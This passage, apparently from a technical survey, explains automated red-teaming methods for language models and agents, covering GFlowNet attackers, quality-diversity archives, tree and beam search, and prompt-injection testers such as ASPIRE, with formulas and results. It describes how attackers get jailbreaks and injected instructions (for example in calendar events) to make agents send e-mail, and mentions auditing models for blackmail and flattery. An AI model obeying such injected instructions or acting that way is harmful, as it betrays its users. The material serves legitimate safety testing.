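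In the two-attack example, suppose the attacker writes the strong attack 95% of the time and has the right Z, 1.2. The mismatch for the strong attack is ln(1.2 × 0.95/0.9) = +0.24, so training makes it less likely. For the weak attack it is ln(1.2 × 0.05/0.3) = −1.61, so training makes it more likely. GRPO would do the opposite, because the strong attack scores above the group average.

The loss also applies to any text, so the attacker can learn from attacks that it wrote much earlier or that came from another source.

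### Harm, naturalness and temperature

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Diverse Attacks on Large Language Models for Robust Red-Teaming*, were the first to use GFlowNets to red-team language models. They built on *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models* (2023), which used GFlowNet training to make a language model sample from a chosen distribution. Their reward is

R(x) = H(x)^(1/β) · a₀(x)^(1/γ).

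- **H(x), the harm factor,** is the judge's probability that a reply is harmful, averaged over five replies. The average is geometric (the fifth root of the product).
- **a₀(x), the naturalness factor,** is again the starting model's probability of writing x.
- **β and γ, the reward temperatures,** set how sharply the reward separates high scores from low ones. Smaller values separate them more.

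This resembles the failure distribution, q(x)·f(x)/μ, but it uses a language model's probability instead of the users' and a power of the judge's score instead of the failure rate. Lee and colleagues set the temperature β to 0.1, which raises the harm score to the tenth power. Two attacks with harm scores of 0.9 and 0.3 then have rewards in a ratio of 3¹⁰, or about 59,000 to 1. A perfect proportional sampler would have less than a 2% chance of writing the weaker attack once in 1,000 attempts, so a temperature this low can bring back the collapse that the new objective was meant to prevent.

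A temperature of 1 has the opposite problem, because failed attacks vastly outnumber successful ones. If one attack scores 0.9 and a million others score 0.001 each, the million have a combined reward of 1,000, and the sampler produces the successful attack less than 0.1% of the time. Lowering the temperature β to 0.1 raises the scores to the tenth power, which makes the combined reward of the million negligible. But as the temperature falls further, small differences in score between good attacks have a large effect on how often each is sampled. An attack that scores 0.95 is sampled 1.7 times as often as one that scores 0.90 when β is 0.1, and about 220 times as often when β is 0.01, although a judge's scores could easily vary by 0.05.

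Ordinary reinforcement learning with a drift penalty has a similar best solution. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) shows that this solution is proportional to a₀(x)·exp(reward/β), where β is now the weight of the penalty. Much of the difference between a maximiser and a proportional sampler is therefore the temperature, set here by β. At a common weight of 0.001, a reward gap of 0.1 makes one answer more than 10⁴³ times as likely as another. In Hong and colleagues' curiosity method, the drift and entropy weights add up to 0.011, so the same gap would give a ratio of about 9,000 to 1 before counting the novelty terms.

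Real attackers can't match a target distribution exactly, which makes low temperatures even riskier. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that, when β is small, an attacker with a slightly higher success rate counts as a better fit even if it is much narrower. For example, dropping two of three equally common approaches worsens the paper's measure of fit by ln 3, or about 1.1, while a gain in success rate improves it by the gain divided by β. At β = 0.01, a gain of just over one percentage point outweighs the loss of both approaches.

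The naturalness factor also narrows the search. If γ is 1 and two attacks have the same harm score, the one that is 1,000 times less likely under the starting model stays 1,000 times rarer, whatever the value of β. GX-Chen and colleagues prove the equivalent result for the drift penalty. The naturalness factor penalizes long attacks most, because every extra token lowers a₀(x). Lee and colleagues print three attacks with nearly perfect harm scores. For the ten-word attack, that factor is more than 10²⁴ times what it is for either longer one.

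### Why Lee and colleagues added an imitation stage

Lee and colleagues found it hard to choose temperatures that gave both success and variety. They varied β between 0.01 and 1, and the GFlowNet attacker either succeeded often with similar attacks or wrote varied attacks that seldom worked. They therefore train in two stages, starting from a small GPT-2 model that has already seen 3,003 harmful prompts:

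1. **GFlowNet stage.** The attacker trains with the trajectory-balance loss on a mix of new attacks, sampled at various levels of randomness, and stored ones. The program saves every attack that scores above 0.7 for harm and isn't too unnatural.
2. **Imitation stage.** The program resets the attacker to its starting point and trains it to reproduce the saved attacks, all with equal weight.

Saved attacks have equal weights, so one with a score of 0.75 counts as much as one with 0.99. The finished attacker therefore doesn't sample in proportion to reward. The GFlowNet collects varied attacks, and a threshold then replaces the steep reward.

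The table gives ASR per attempt for attackers trained against Gemma-2b-it, a small Google model from 2024, and then tried on other models.

| Attacker | Gemma-2b-it | Gemma-7b-it | Llama-3-70b | Llama-2-70b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only for success | 98% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Curiosity | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GFlowNet stage only | 12% | 15% | 13% | 5% |
| Both stages | 85% | 68% | 52% | 23% |

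The attacker trained only for success wrote nearly the same prompt every time. That prompt worked on only one of the ten other models tested, Mistral-7B, where it succeeded 91% of the time. Testing only on Mistral would have overstated how well the prompt transferred. With both stages, attacks worked on all ten models. A similar attacker, trained against Llama-2-7b-chat, succeeded against GPT-4o in 65% of attempts.

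The imitation stage is quick, taking two hours for Llama-2-7b-chat after nearly 42 for the GFlowNet stage, but it needs a good collection of attacks to train on. Lee and colleagues collected 9,021 attacks on that model with the GFlowNet and none with the curiosity method. The attacker trained on those 9,021 had an ASR of 63% and a mean embedding distance of 0.68.

They also trained separate copies of Gemma-2b-it to refuse 1,024 attacks from each method, then attacked each copy. New attacks from the two-stage attacker succeeded 3.75% of the time against the model trained on its own attacks, and 81% to 92% of the time against the others. Much of that gap could come from training and testing on the same attacker. A fairer test used attacks that GPT-2 wrote after seeing a few examples. These succeeded 1.7% of the time against the model trained on two-stage attacks and mostly 15% to 19% against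 the others. The paper also claims robustness to attackers trained by ordinary reinforcement learning, but those attackers scored 0% against every model, so this test doesn't show that any defence is better than another. The training barely changed scores on six general benchmarks.

Ozcam, Onen and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Attacks for LLMs with GFlowNets*, repeated the two-stage method with newer models, a Qwen3 attacker and a Gemma 3 target. The attack success rate rose from 8% to 79%, while the average similarity between attacks fell slightly, from 0.62 to 0.54, which they still consider too high. They also trained an attacker in Turkish. Its attacks were more similar to one another than the English ones were, and they succeeded much less often against a larger Gemma 3 model.

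### Stable-GFlowNet

A GFlowNet can succeed almost every time and still produce a narrow range of attacks. In the baseline red-teaming results used in *Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony* (Bartoldson, Venkatraman and colleagues, 2025), one GFlowNet reached 100% success against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a mean embedding distance of only 0.32.

Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *Stable-GFlowNet*, blame the learned Z and noisy rewards. If the estimate of Z is ten times too large, the mismatch for every attack is too high by ln 10, or 2.3, and training pushes down even attacks that already have the right probability. Over many samples these pushes cancel out, since the probabilities must add up to 1, but in a small batch they add a lot of noise. Bartoldson and colleagues had already replaced the learned Z with an estimate from each batch. Kwon and colleagues remove it by comparing two attacks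 at a time:

(ln[a(x₁)/a(x₂)] − ln[R(x₁)/R(x₂)])².

Z would appear in both a(x₁) and a(x₂), so it cancels. In the two-attack example, the loss is zero when the strong attack is three times as likely as the weak one, whatever Z is. The loss averaged over all pairs is twice the variance of ln a(x) − ln R(x). It is zero only if that difference is the same for every attack, which again means the attacker samples in proportion to reward.

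The program also skips pairs whose rewards differ by less than a factor of about 1.6, because a gap that small may be chance variation in the target's replies. It removes the naturalness factor from the reward and instead gives no reward to an attack if the average log-probability of its seven least likely tokens is too low. Naturalness doesn't affect the reward of attacks that pass this filter, so the search no longer favours short or commonplace ones.

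Kwon and colleagues used small Qwen2.5 models as attacker and target, and sampled 1,024 attacks from each method. They grouped successful attacks by embedding similarity and counted each group as one unique attack. Over three runs, Stable-GFlowNet averaged 134 unique attacks with a 93% success rate, an ordinary GFlowNet averaged 18 with 94%, and an attacker trained with plain reinforcement learning averaged 3 with 92%. When they tried the same attacks on OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B, Stable-GFlowNet had 90 unique attacks and a 51% success rate, and the ordinary GFlowNet had 6 and 31%.

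The pairwise loss gives the method its theory, but tests of the separate parts suggest that the filter did more.

| Loss | Naturalness | Unique attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory balance | Factor in the reward | 14 |
| Pairs | Factor in the reward | 20 |
| Trajectory balance | Filter | 67 |
| Batch average in place of Z | Filter | 106 |
| Pairs | Filter | 108 |
| Pairs, skipping small gaps | Filter | 121 |

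Switching to the filter raised the ordinary GFlowNet from 14 unique attacks to 67. Removing the learned Z added about 40 more, though Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that a simple batch average worked as well as comparing pairs. Comparing pairs also makes it possible to skip those with similar rewards. Without the learned Z or the filter, both the batch-average and pairwise losses found no unique attacks, because the judge gives gibberish a moderate harm score and the attackers converged on it.

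Most of the gain therefore came from choosing a different distribution to sample from, and less from sampling it more accurately.

Stable-GFlowNet's 134 unique attacks come from about 950 successes. Jailbreak-R1, a larger attacker that Kwon and colleagues didn't retrain for this target, had only about 75 successes, but nearly all were unique, and their mean embedding distance was 0.80, compared with 0.48 for Stable-GFlowNet. Stable-GFlowNet finds more unique attacks per attempt, but this doesn't mean its successes are more spread out.

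Safety training experiments give some evidence that Stable-GFlowNet covers more attacks than the ordinary GFlowNet. After Kwon and colleagues trained the target to refuse the ordinary GFlowNet's attacks, Stable-GFlowNet still succeeded in 23% of attempts. After they trained the target to refuse Stable-GFlowNet's attacks, the ordinary GFlowNet succeeded in 0.03%.

### Failures that the judge scores low

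A proportional sampler reproduces its judge's errors. If the judge gives a harmful reply a score of 0.01 because the attack was framed as fiction, as some of Bin Safi's small judges might, the attack's reward is 90 times smaller than that of an attack with a score of 0.9. At β = 0.1, it is more than 10¹⁹ times smaller. No change to the loss can fix this, because the attacker would be matching its target distribution correctly.

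Attacks that work only some of the time are also sampled too rarely, even with a perfect judge. Suppose a harmful reply scores 0.9 and a refusal scores 0.01. With Lee and colleagues' geometric average and β = 0.1, one refusal in five replies divides the harm factor by 90², or 8,100. An attack that works four times in five would almost never be sampled, although testers would want to know about it.

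The sampler generates false alarms as readily as real attacks that earn the same reward. When Lee and colleagues used an older hate-speech classifier as the judge for Llama-2-7b-chat, the attacker learned to write prompts that the target refused, but the classifier scored the refusals as high as 0.96. Llama Guard scored the same replies at 0.02 or less. Stable-GFlowNet did better on a similar check. When ShieldGemma-9B, a judge not used in training, scored its attacks, the success rate held at 94% and 107 attacks still counted as unique.

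### Attacks that the attacker never proposes

The proof that zero loss means proportional sampling assumes zero loss on every possible text, but training measures the loss only on texts that somebody has proposed. Suppose the attacker always writes the strong attack and has learned Z = 0.9. The loss on that attack is (ln(0.9 × 1/0.9))² = 0, so training looks finished. If the weak attack has a probability of one in a billion, its loss is about 385, but seeing it would take around a billion samples. Comparing pairs has the same problem, because no pair will contain the weak attack.

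*Loss-Guided Auxiliary Agents for Overcoming Mode Collapse in GFlowNets* (Malek, Sharma and Lahlou, 2025) demonstrates this with a chain of about 100 positions. At each position the program either stops or moves on, and it earns a high reward only for stopping at the very beginning or the very end. A correct sampler would stop at each end about a third of the time. But the program soon learned to stop at the beginning, which made the far end even harder to reach. It typically needed around 190,000 attempts to get there. An attack that depends on a long run of individually unlikely words presents the same difficulty.

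The trajectory-balance loss works with texts from any source, so testers can also train on attacks written by people or generated by other methods. Malek and colleagues instead train a second sampler that earns extra reward where the first has a high loss. On one sequence-generation task, their method found over 40 times as many distinct solutions as earlier methods, but they didn't try it on language-model attacks. *Active Attacks* (2025) combines GFlowNets with a changing target.

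Bartoldson and colleagues run many copies of the attacker in parallel and pool the attacks they find. On a GPT-2 target, going from 4 processors to 64 raised the success rate from 94.5% to 97.6% and the mean embedding distance between attacks from 0.42 to 0.49. A single slower GFlowNet had reached a distance of 0.65. Because all the copies come from the same attacker, adding more of them does little to find attacks that it almost never writes.

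## Archives and search trees

A proportional sampler can only spread its attempts over attacks that it already writes occasionally. An archive-based method avoids this limit. It keeps a labelled collection of attacks, finds a kind that is missing or weak, and prompts the attacker to write that kind next. Search-tree methods also record earlier attempts, but they use the record to choose which attack or conversation to continue.

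### One cycle by hand

A quality-diversity archive is a grid in which each cell stands for one kind of attack and holds the best attack of that kind so far. The standard way to fill one is MAP-Elites, a method that Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune introduced in 2015. If d(x) is the cell that attack x belongs to and H(x) is its harm score, the method looks, for every cell z, for the attack that

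maximises H(x), subject to d(x) = z.

Here is a small archive with two kinds of harm and three attack styles. The numbers are the judge's harm scores.

| | Role play | Misspellings | Posing as an authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Hacking | 0.60 | 0.20 | empty |

One cycle runs like this:

1. **Parent.** The program draws a stored attack at random, say the role-play attack for fraud.
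2. **Destination.** It picks a cell to improve, favouring weak and empty ones. Here it picks hacking by posing as an authority.
3. **Mutation.** A language model rewrites the parent twice, once for the new harm and once for the new style.
4. **Similarity check.** The program drops the result if it shares too much wording with the parent.
5. **Test.** The target replies, and the judge gives the reply a score of 0.15.
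6. **Update.** The cell is empty, so the new attack goes in. In an occupied cell, it would have to beat the attack already there.

A greedy search that keeps its five best attacks would discard this one, because the other five all score at least 0.20. The archive keeps it because no other attack occupies its cell. In the next cycle, the program might draw it as the parent and rewrite it for fraud. If the result scores 0.55, it replaces the fraud attack that scored 0.35, so a nearly useless attack has led to a better one in another cell.

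A program that favours weak cells wastes attempts when the target never fails on some combination of harm and style, because that cell stays weak and the program keeps going back to it.

### Rainbow Teaming

*Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) was the first to attack language models this way. Its grid combined ten kinds of harm with ten attack styles, giving 100 cells. It used the cycle above, with two changes from MAP-Elites. First, it chooses a cell before writing the attack, whereas MAP-Elites makes a new solution and then works out which cell it belongs to. Choosing the cell first means that no classifier is needed and the attacker can't neglect whole categories. Second, the judge compares two replies and picks the more harmful one instead of scoring each separately, so the search can still find a better attack after one has reached the maximum score.

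After 2,000 rounds, 92% of the stored attacks worked on Llama 2-chat 7B and Llama 3-Instruct 8B, and 98% worked on Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. All four models are small and now out of date. These percentages are ASRs per scenario, with each cell treated as a scenario, and they exclude attempts that failed during the search.

Samvelyan and colleagues tested whether the stored attacks were useful as parents. Attacks succeeded less often when the program wrote each one from scratch or mutated attacks only within their own cell. In a separate experiment, the program searched for trivia questions that the target answers wrongly. It filled 97% of that grid when it built on earlier questions and 90% when it wrote each question from scratch.

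Removing the similarity check raised ASR per scenario from 92% to 99%, but it also raised self-BLEU from 0.42 to 0.79, so the attacks shared much more wording. The program was reusing a few very effective prompts across many cells. A handful of attacks can fill all 100 cells this way because the categories overlap. For example, a role-play request can also contain misspellings.

The results also depend heavily on the judge. In one test, Samvelyan and colleagues wrote 1,000 attacks for 100 specific harmful requests. Llama Guard classified 66 attacks as successful, covering 41 of the requests. The benchmark's own classifier counted 8, covering 7. An earlier method, PAIR, did worse by both counts (14 and 1) when it used the same attacker model, so the ranking was the same with either judge.

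Keeping only one attack per cell also limits how many attacks a run can return. *RainbowPlus* (2025) keeps every attack that passes a score threshold and a check on wording, so a cell can hold several good attacks.

### Training attackers to fill the cells

Rainbow Teaming never trains its attacker. It only gives it different instructions and different parents. Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (QDRT), use the grid to train attackers instead. Their grid has 14 kinds of harm and 11 styles, or 154 cells. The program names a cell, the attacker writes an attack for it, and the reward is

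P(harm matches) · P(style matches) · H(x),

where judge models supply all three factors. Suppose an attack scores 0.9 for harm and 0.8 for the right kind of harm, but only 0.1 for the right style. Its reward is 0.072, so an attacker can't get by on one effective style. Multiplying the scores closes the loophole that let Beutel and colleagues' jailbreak attacker ignore its assigned goal.

QDRT trains four attackers built on GPT-2 and gives each a share of the styles. Every 400 steps, the program reassigns the styles according to what each attacker tends to write. The attackers learn partly from stored attacks, using the GFlowNet method of Lee, Kim and colleagues. The attacks are stored in a grid with room for several per cell, so a common kind of attack can't crowd out the rest.

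To compare methods, Wang and colleagues sort each method's attacks into the 154 cells and keep the most harmful one in each cell. The QD-score is the sum of the kept attacks' harm scores. Their coverage measure is the share of cells that hold any attack, even a failed one, so it is looser than counting only cells with a confirmed success. The figures below are for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and the last column divides the QD-score by the number of occupied cells.

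| Method | QD-score | Occupied cells | Mean harm per occupied cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow Teaming | 32.1 | 40% | 0.52 |
| Plain reinforcement learning | 64.2 | 58% | 0.72 |
| Fine-tuned to write for a named cell | 64.0 | 75% | 0.55 |
| GFlowNet | 80.2 | 74% | 0.70 |
| QDRT | 102.2 | 96% | 0.69 |

QDRT outperforms the GFlowNet only because it fills more cells; the attacks in the occupied cells are about equally harmful. Per occupied cell, QDRT's attacks were slightly less harmful than the GFlowNet's on Gemma-2-9B and slightly more harmful on Qwen2.5-7B, and it filled 98% of the cells on both. Some of that coverage requires no reinforcement learning. An attacker trained only to write attacks for a named cell fills as many cells as the GFlowNet, which doesn't use the grid.

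Rainbow Teaming's 40% looks surprisingly low for a method designed to fill a grid. The starting prompts and the grid differ from those in its original paper, but the labelling probably matters too. Rainbow Teaming files each attack under the requested style, whereas here a judge model classifies the attack by its actual style. If many "misspelling" attacks contain hardly any misspellings, the judge will move them to cells that are already occupied.

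QDRT's attackers trained against a style judge, so they could have learned to exploit its mistakes. Wang and colleagues therefore relabelled the styles with a newer model not used in training. QDRT's QD-scores fell by 2% to 10%, but it stayed well ahead on all three targets. They didn't recheck the harm scores, which come from the same Llama Guard model that rewarded the attackers.

### Niches that nobody listed

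A grid made by hand contains only the kinds of failure its author thought of. The program files an attack of any other kind under the nearest label. There it competes with an ordinary attack of the listed kind, and the program deletes it if it scores lower. Samvelyan and colleagues name the fixed categories as a limitation, and the technique lists that testers use for prompt injection have the same limitation.

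Shelar and Desell (2026), in *Diversifying Toxicity Search in Large Language Models Through Speciation*, let the groups form during the search. The distance between two prompts is

0.7 · (1 − cosine similarity)/2 + 0.3 · (difference between the replies),

where the second part compares eight scores that a moderation service gives to each reply, such as those for threats and insults. Each group, or species, has a leader, which is its most toxic prompt. A new prompt joins a species if it is close enough to the leader. If it fits nowhere, it goes into a reserve pool of up to 500 prompts, where similar ones can later form a new species with it. A species holds at most 25 prompts. The program stops breeding from a species that hasn't improved for seven generations, but keeps its members.

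The reserve pool protects an unlisted attack from stronger attacks of other kinds, as the empty cell protected the weak attack in the small grid.

Shelar and Desell compared this with the same evolutionary search without species, using Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct as both attacker and target. Over five runs of each, the highest toxicity was 0.73 with species and 0.47 without (the paper also mentions a single score of 1.0). The median of the ten most toxic prompts was 0.66 with species and 0.45 without. The 95th percentile was about 0.30 either way, so typical prompts were no more toxic. In this test, protecting variety helped the search find more extreme failures than a greedy search did.

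Each run ended with 12 to 28 species. Their leaders were far apart, but the program merges species whose leaders are close, which guarantees some separation. The comparison also doesn't include a hand-made grid, and all the scores come from one moderation service.

The species probably separate topics more than techniques. Two species merge if their leaders are less than 0.25 apart. If the leaders' replies get identical moderation scores, the formula gives a distance below 0.25 whenever the cosine similarity is above 0.29. In Song and colleagues' tests, different strategies for the same request had similarities of 0.55 to 0.65, well above that threshold, though with other embedding models. A new strategy will therefore rarely create a new species unless it also changes the kind of reply.

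Unsupervised niches therefore save the tester from listing the groups, but what counts as different now depends on the embedding model, and what counts as a failure still depends on the judge. A search scored for toxicity won't detect that the target has revealed a password. The tester also loses the grid's empty cells, which show which combinations have no attack yet, so after finding 21 species the tester can't tell how many others exist.

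### Go-Explore: an archive of situations

For a target that acts over many steps, an archive can store situations instead of attacks. Go-Explore, a reinforcement learning algorithm, saves each new state it reaches, whether or not the state looks promising. It then returns to a saved state it has seldom visited and tries something different from there.

Bhatt, Wood and colleagues (2026), in *Large Empirical Case Study*, used it to look for prompt injections in an agent built on GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model from 2024. The agent could read files, send e-mail and run commands, and some of the files contained hidden instructions. A "finding" was any episode that set off a detector. A finding counted as a "verified attack" only if it could be traced from an instruction in untrusted text to a dangerous action that followed immediately and succeeded. Between 70% and 90% of the findings were false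 alarms.

The paper's ledger lists 13 verified attacks, in three experiments out of a project with 28 runs. With counts this small, the setup mattered a great deal. Bhatt and colleagues tried two ways of deciding whether a state is new, each with five random seeds:

- **Tools only.** Two states are the same if the agent used the same tools. This averaged 1.8 findings per seed. Its weakness is that refusals all look alike, whatever the user asked for, so they share one entry in the archive.
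- **Tools and messages.** The recent user messages also count. This averaged 4.6 findings, but single seeds ranged so widely that the standard deviation was 6.0.

One seed produced 16 findings with the second method, and others produced few or none. Neither method won consistently.

This makes the paper's other comparisons hard to interpret, because most of them used only that seed. For instance, adding rewards for promising signs cut the findings from 16 to 1, but 16 was unusually high, so some of the fall could be chance. In another test, the rewards raised the findings to 18, but none was a verified attack. This is more convincing evidence that the search had learned to set off the detector.

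The study also shows that the number of attacks can grow without adding new types. A single "enhanced" agent found five attacks, all of one type, while three simpler agents together found two attacks of two types. In a larger test, not included in the ledger, about 20 agents with different seeds found four types. Using 100 agents raised the number of attacks to 54 but added no new types.

### The upper-confidence rule

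Go-Explore's preference for seldom-visited states leaves open how far to favour them over ones that have worked. The upper-confidence rule settles this with a formula. In a search tree, each branch is an attack or an opening turn, and the branches below it are its continuations. The program scores every branch and continues from the one with the highest

r̄ + c · √(2 ln N / (n + 1)),

where r̄ is the branch's average reward so far, n is the number of times the program has chosen it, N is the number of choices made in total, and c sets how much exploration counts.

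Suppose the program has made 100 choices and c is 0.5. A good branch has succeeded in 48 of 80 visits, and a poor one has failed on both of its visits.

| | Average reward | Exploration bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good branch, 80 visits | 0.60 | 0.17 | 0.77 |
| Poor branch, 2 visits | 0.00 | 0.88 | 0.88 |

The program tries the poor branch, because two failures are weak evidence that it never works. If the branch fails again, its total drops to 0.76, just below that of the good branch. The program then returns to the good branch for only about six visits. By then ln N has grown a little and the good branch's bonus has shrunk, so the program tries the poor branch again. With c at 0.1, the good branch's total would be 0.63 and the poor branch's 0.18, and the program would not try the poor branch for a very long time.

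Yu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *GPTFUZZER*, applied this rule from software fuzzing to jailbreaking. Their program starts with jailbreak templates that people had posted online, picks one, has a language model rewrite it, and inserts a harmful question. It keeps the rewritten template only if the attack succeeds, so it would have discarded the weak attack from the small grid.

Yu and colleagues found the rule efficient, but they warn that an early success can lead it to favour one template and its descendants. One reason is that a newly stored template has no visits, so it gets the largest possible bonus. If most new templates descend from the same original, the exploration bonus sends the program back to that family. They therefore designed a variant of tree search to balance efficiency against variety.

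### Beam search and Value Probes

Beam search is simpler. At each step it extends every remaining branch, ranks all the extensions, keeps a fixed number of the best and permanently discards the rest. In the example above, a beam search with room for one branch would keep the good one and never return to the other. Its advantages are that the amount of computation is known in advance and that it can test all the branches at a given depth in parallel.

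*Value Probes* (Jao and Lampinen, 2026) applies tree search to whole conversations. The program keeps four conversations going at a time. On each turn, an auditor model writes two possible next messages for each conversation, the target answers all eight, and the program keeps the best four of the resulting conversations. A 12-turn search uses 96 replies from the target.

The ranking should favour conversations that are heading for a failure, even if nothing has gone wrong yet. Jao and Lampinen define the value of a turn along a single conversation as

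V = (judge's score now) + 0.9 · (value of the next turn).

If the target first misbehaves three turns later, with a score of 1, the present turn gets a value of 0.9³, or 0.73. A Value Probe estimates this value as a weighted sum of the target's internal activations (the numbers it computes while writing its reply). The probe takes almost no compute, whereas ranking with a large judge model takes 288 extra calls per audit. But the probe requires access to the model's internals, so outsiders can't use it on a model they reach only through a paid interface.

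The experiments targeted Google's Gemma 3 models and measured the highest judge score reached in each audit, averaged over 18 kinds of misbehaviour such as flattery and blackmail. The baseline, given the same number of tokens, was Petri, a widely used tool in which the auditor itself decides when to go back and try another path.

| Method | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
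| Petri | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Beam search, random survivors | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Beam search, Value Probe | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Beam search, Claude Opus 4.8 as judge | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.76 |

Choosing the survivors at random gives about two-thirds of the Value Probe's gain over Petri, so most of the benefit comes from keeping several conversations going at once, and less from knowing which are best. The probes also worked on new targets. One trained on audits of the 4B model scored 0.79 on the newer Gemma 4 31B, compared with 0.68 for random survivors.

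Jao and Lampinen measured only the peak score, so these results don't show whether the search finds varied failures, and there is some reason to doubt that it does. If a beam search starts with four different openings and keeps four of eight continuations at random on each of 11 turns, there is a 68% chance that all four final conversations descend from the same opening. Ranking by score would probably reduce this variety sooner, because continuations of the same promising conversation tend to score alike. A tester who wants variety could reserve a place for each opening, which would turn the beam into a small archive.

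### DialTree and TreeTeaming

*Tree-Based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization for Red-Teaming Attacks* (Guo, Oroojlooy and colleagues, 2025) introduces DialTree, which trains an attacker with GRPO by growing a tree of conversations. At each turn the attacker writes four possible messages per conversation. DialTree removes any that are in the wrong format or have strayed from the assigned goal. If too many are left, it keeps a random selection instead of ranking them by score, so a conversation that looks unpromising is as likely to be kept as any other. A conversation that succeeds stops there and counts towards the reward.

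Without the two filters, the attack success rate fell by an average of 25 percentage points on three targets. Training on separate conversations instead of a tree lowered it by about 10 points. But the topic filter may remove attacks that deliberately start far from their goal.

Adding branches increased variety only up to four messages per turn. Average self-BLEU during training fell from 0.55 with one message per turn to 0.22 with two and 0.16 with four, but rose to 0.27 with eight because the attacker began to write similar messages. Running more parallel copies of a GFlowNet attacker also increases variety only up to a point.

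The trained attacker works without the tree. In single conversations of up to five turns, it succeeded on 81.5% of harmful requests, averaged over 12 targets that included GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet. It had trained only against a one-billion-parameter Llama model. Guo and colleagues read its conversations and found strategies absent from its starting examples, such as mixing languages, but they didn't count them.

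Li, Li and Shao (2026), in *TreeTeaming*, build a tree of strategies instead of messages. The targets are models that take both images and text. Each leaf describes one way to attack, and the branches above the leaves are broader categories, such as misleading context. A language model decides whether to refine an existing strategy or invent a new one, using a threshold that falls as the tree grows:

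threshold = the larger of 0.4 · (1 − N/15) and 0.1,

where N is the number of strategies so far and 15 is the maximum. The model refines the most successful strategy above the threshold, but it may refine each one only twice. If none qualifies, it invents a new one. A strategy that works 20% of the time is below the threshold of 0.29 when there are four strategies, and above the threshold of 0.19 when there are eight. Until then it stays in the tree. Nothing gets deleted for scoring badly, though a refined description does replace the old one.

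Even the best strategy can be refined only twice, which prevents the lock-in that Yu and colleagues warned about. The tree is another way to address the problem of hand-made grids, because the model is given the whole tree when it invents a strategy and can add a new category. The list of categories therefore grows during the search, and each category has a name, unlike Shelar and Desell's species.

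To test whether the categories help, Li and colleagues replaced the tree with a flat list of strategies. ASR per scenario, with up to five attempts per sample, fell from 87.6% to 71.8% on GPT-4o, from 92.0% to 87.8% on Gemma 3 27B, and from 96.4% to 94.8% on Qwen2.5-VL-32B. The strategies were also closer together in embedding space on all three models. Embedding distance could reflect wording as much as technique, so the drop in ASR on GPT-4o is stronger evidence that the categories help. Without categories, the model tended to propose small variations on strategies it already had.

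## Covering the attack paths of AI agents

An AI agent reads files, messages and web pages and acts through tools, so an attack on it has to get through several steps. Suppose someone hides an instruction in a calendar event. The attack succeeds only if the agent opens the calendar, treats the instruction as something to do, plans a step for it and calls a tool, such as e-mail, with the attacker's details.

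An agent's failure follows a path from a content source, through the tool that reads it and a planning step, to an action. Suppose an attacker plants an instruction in a calendar. If the agent opens the calendar in every test, adopts the instruction in half of them and completes the action in 40% of those, the attack succeeds 20% of the time. The attacker can't tell from the final result which step to work on. Rewording the instruction is useless, for example, if the agent never opens the calendar.

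### Preferring untested paths

The number of paths grows quickly because every source can combine with every action. One simulated agent that works in the chat service Slack has four places where an outsider's text can enter and six tools that change something. With six methods of injection, that makes 144 combinations. A search that favors what has already worked would spend most of its attempts on the few combinations that happened to work first.

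A tester who prefers untested paths also values an attempt for what they would learn from it. Paths share steps, so the tester can learn about many of them from one test. If the agent never reads file names, every attack through file names will fail, whatever its goal. Once a test has shown that calendar text reaches the planner, the tester can check which actions that text can trigger.

One confirmed success proves that an attack path works, but ruling a path out takes more evidence. If four out of four attempts fail, the path's true success rate could still be as high as 53% at the 95% confidence level, since 0.47⁴ is about 0.05. Testers should move a path down the queue after a few failures, but they shouldn't call it safe.

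### ASPIRE's map of the target

ASPIRE, a prompt-injection tester by He and colleagues, is built around a map of the target agent called a behaviour graph. Its points are the places where an attacker's text can enter, the tools that read them, the planner, the tools that act and the data the agent stores. An arrow from one point to another means that content may flow in that direction.

Each arrow has a status, such as untested, supported or blocked, and a record of the tests so far. In one example, text in a calendar event reached the agent in all four tests and led it to send an e-mail in two of them. A route through a confirmation step was blocked, and nobody had yet tested whether the text could get into the agent's long-term memory. The map records what the tester knows about the agent, which may differ from how the agent works internally.

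ASPIRE works like this:

1. **Map.** Before attacking, it reads the descriptions of the agent's role and tools and draws the plausible paths.
2. **Choose.** Two language-model "experts" each propose up to eight tests. The Explore expert looks for kinds of harm that no test has confirmed, neglected places to inject and uncertain arrows. The Exploit expert completes attacks that got part of the way, repeats confirmed ones and tries them by other routes.
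3. **Write.** Each proposal names only a consequence, an injection method and a place. Another model then writes the injected text, along with an innocent user request that should lead the agent to it.
4. **Run and diagnose.** The program runs the test. If the attack fails, a language model works out where it stalled.
5. **Update.** The result changes the map, and the next round begins.

The Explore expert uses the diagnosis to choose what to change next. If the agent never retrieved the injected text, the expert changes the route or the user's request. If the agent retrieved the text and ignored it, the expert keeps the route and changes how the user's task is framed. Leaving the wording to a separate model also keeps the experts from using up a run rewriting one prompt.

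A run has eight rounds, so it makes at most 128 tests, which is too few to try each of the 144 combinations for the Slack agent once.

### What exploring and exploiting each found

ASPIRE counts each combination of consequence, method and place as a unique vulnerability, so its count can be higher or lower than the number of repairs needed. If an agent trusts everything in its calendar, that single weakness can count as ten vulnerabilities with ten different consequences. Two attacks that differ only in the tools they pass through count as one, even if they need separate repairs.

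He and colleagues tested ASPIRE on AgentDojo, a public set of simulated agents for banking, travel, Slack and office work, and on AgentDyn, a newer set with more complicated tasks. The target was Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash. To see what each expert contributed, they ran ASPIRE with only one expert.

| Experts used | ASR per attempt | Unique vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 45.5% | 24 |
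| Explore only | 40.0% | 81 |
| Both | 52.4% | 96 |

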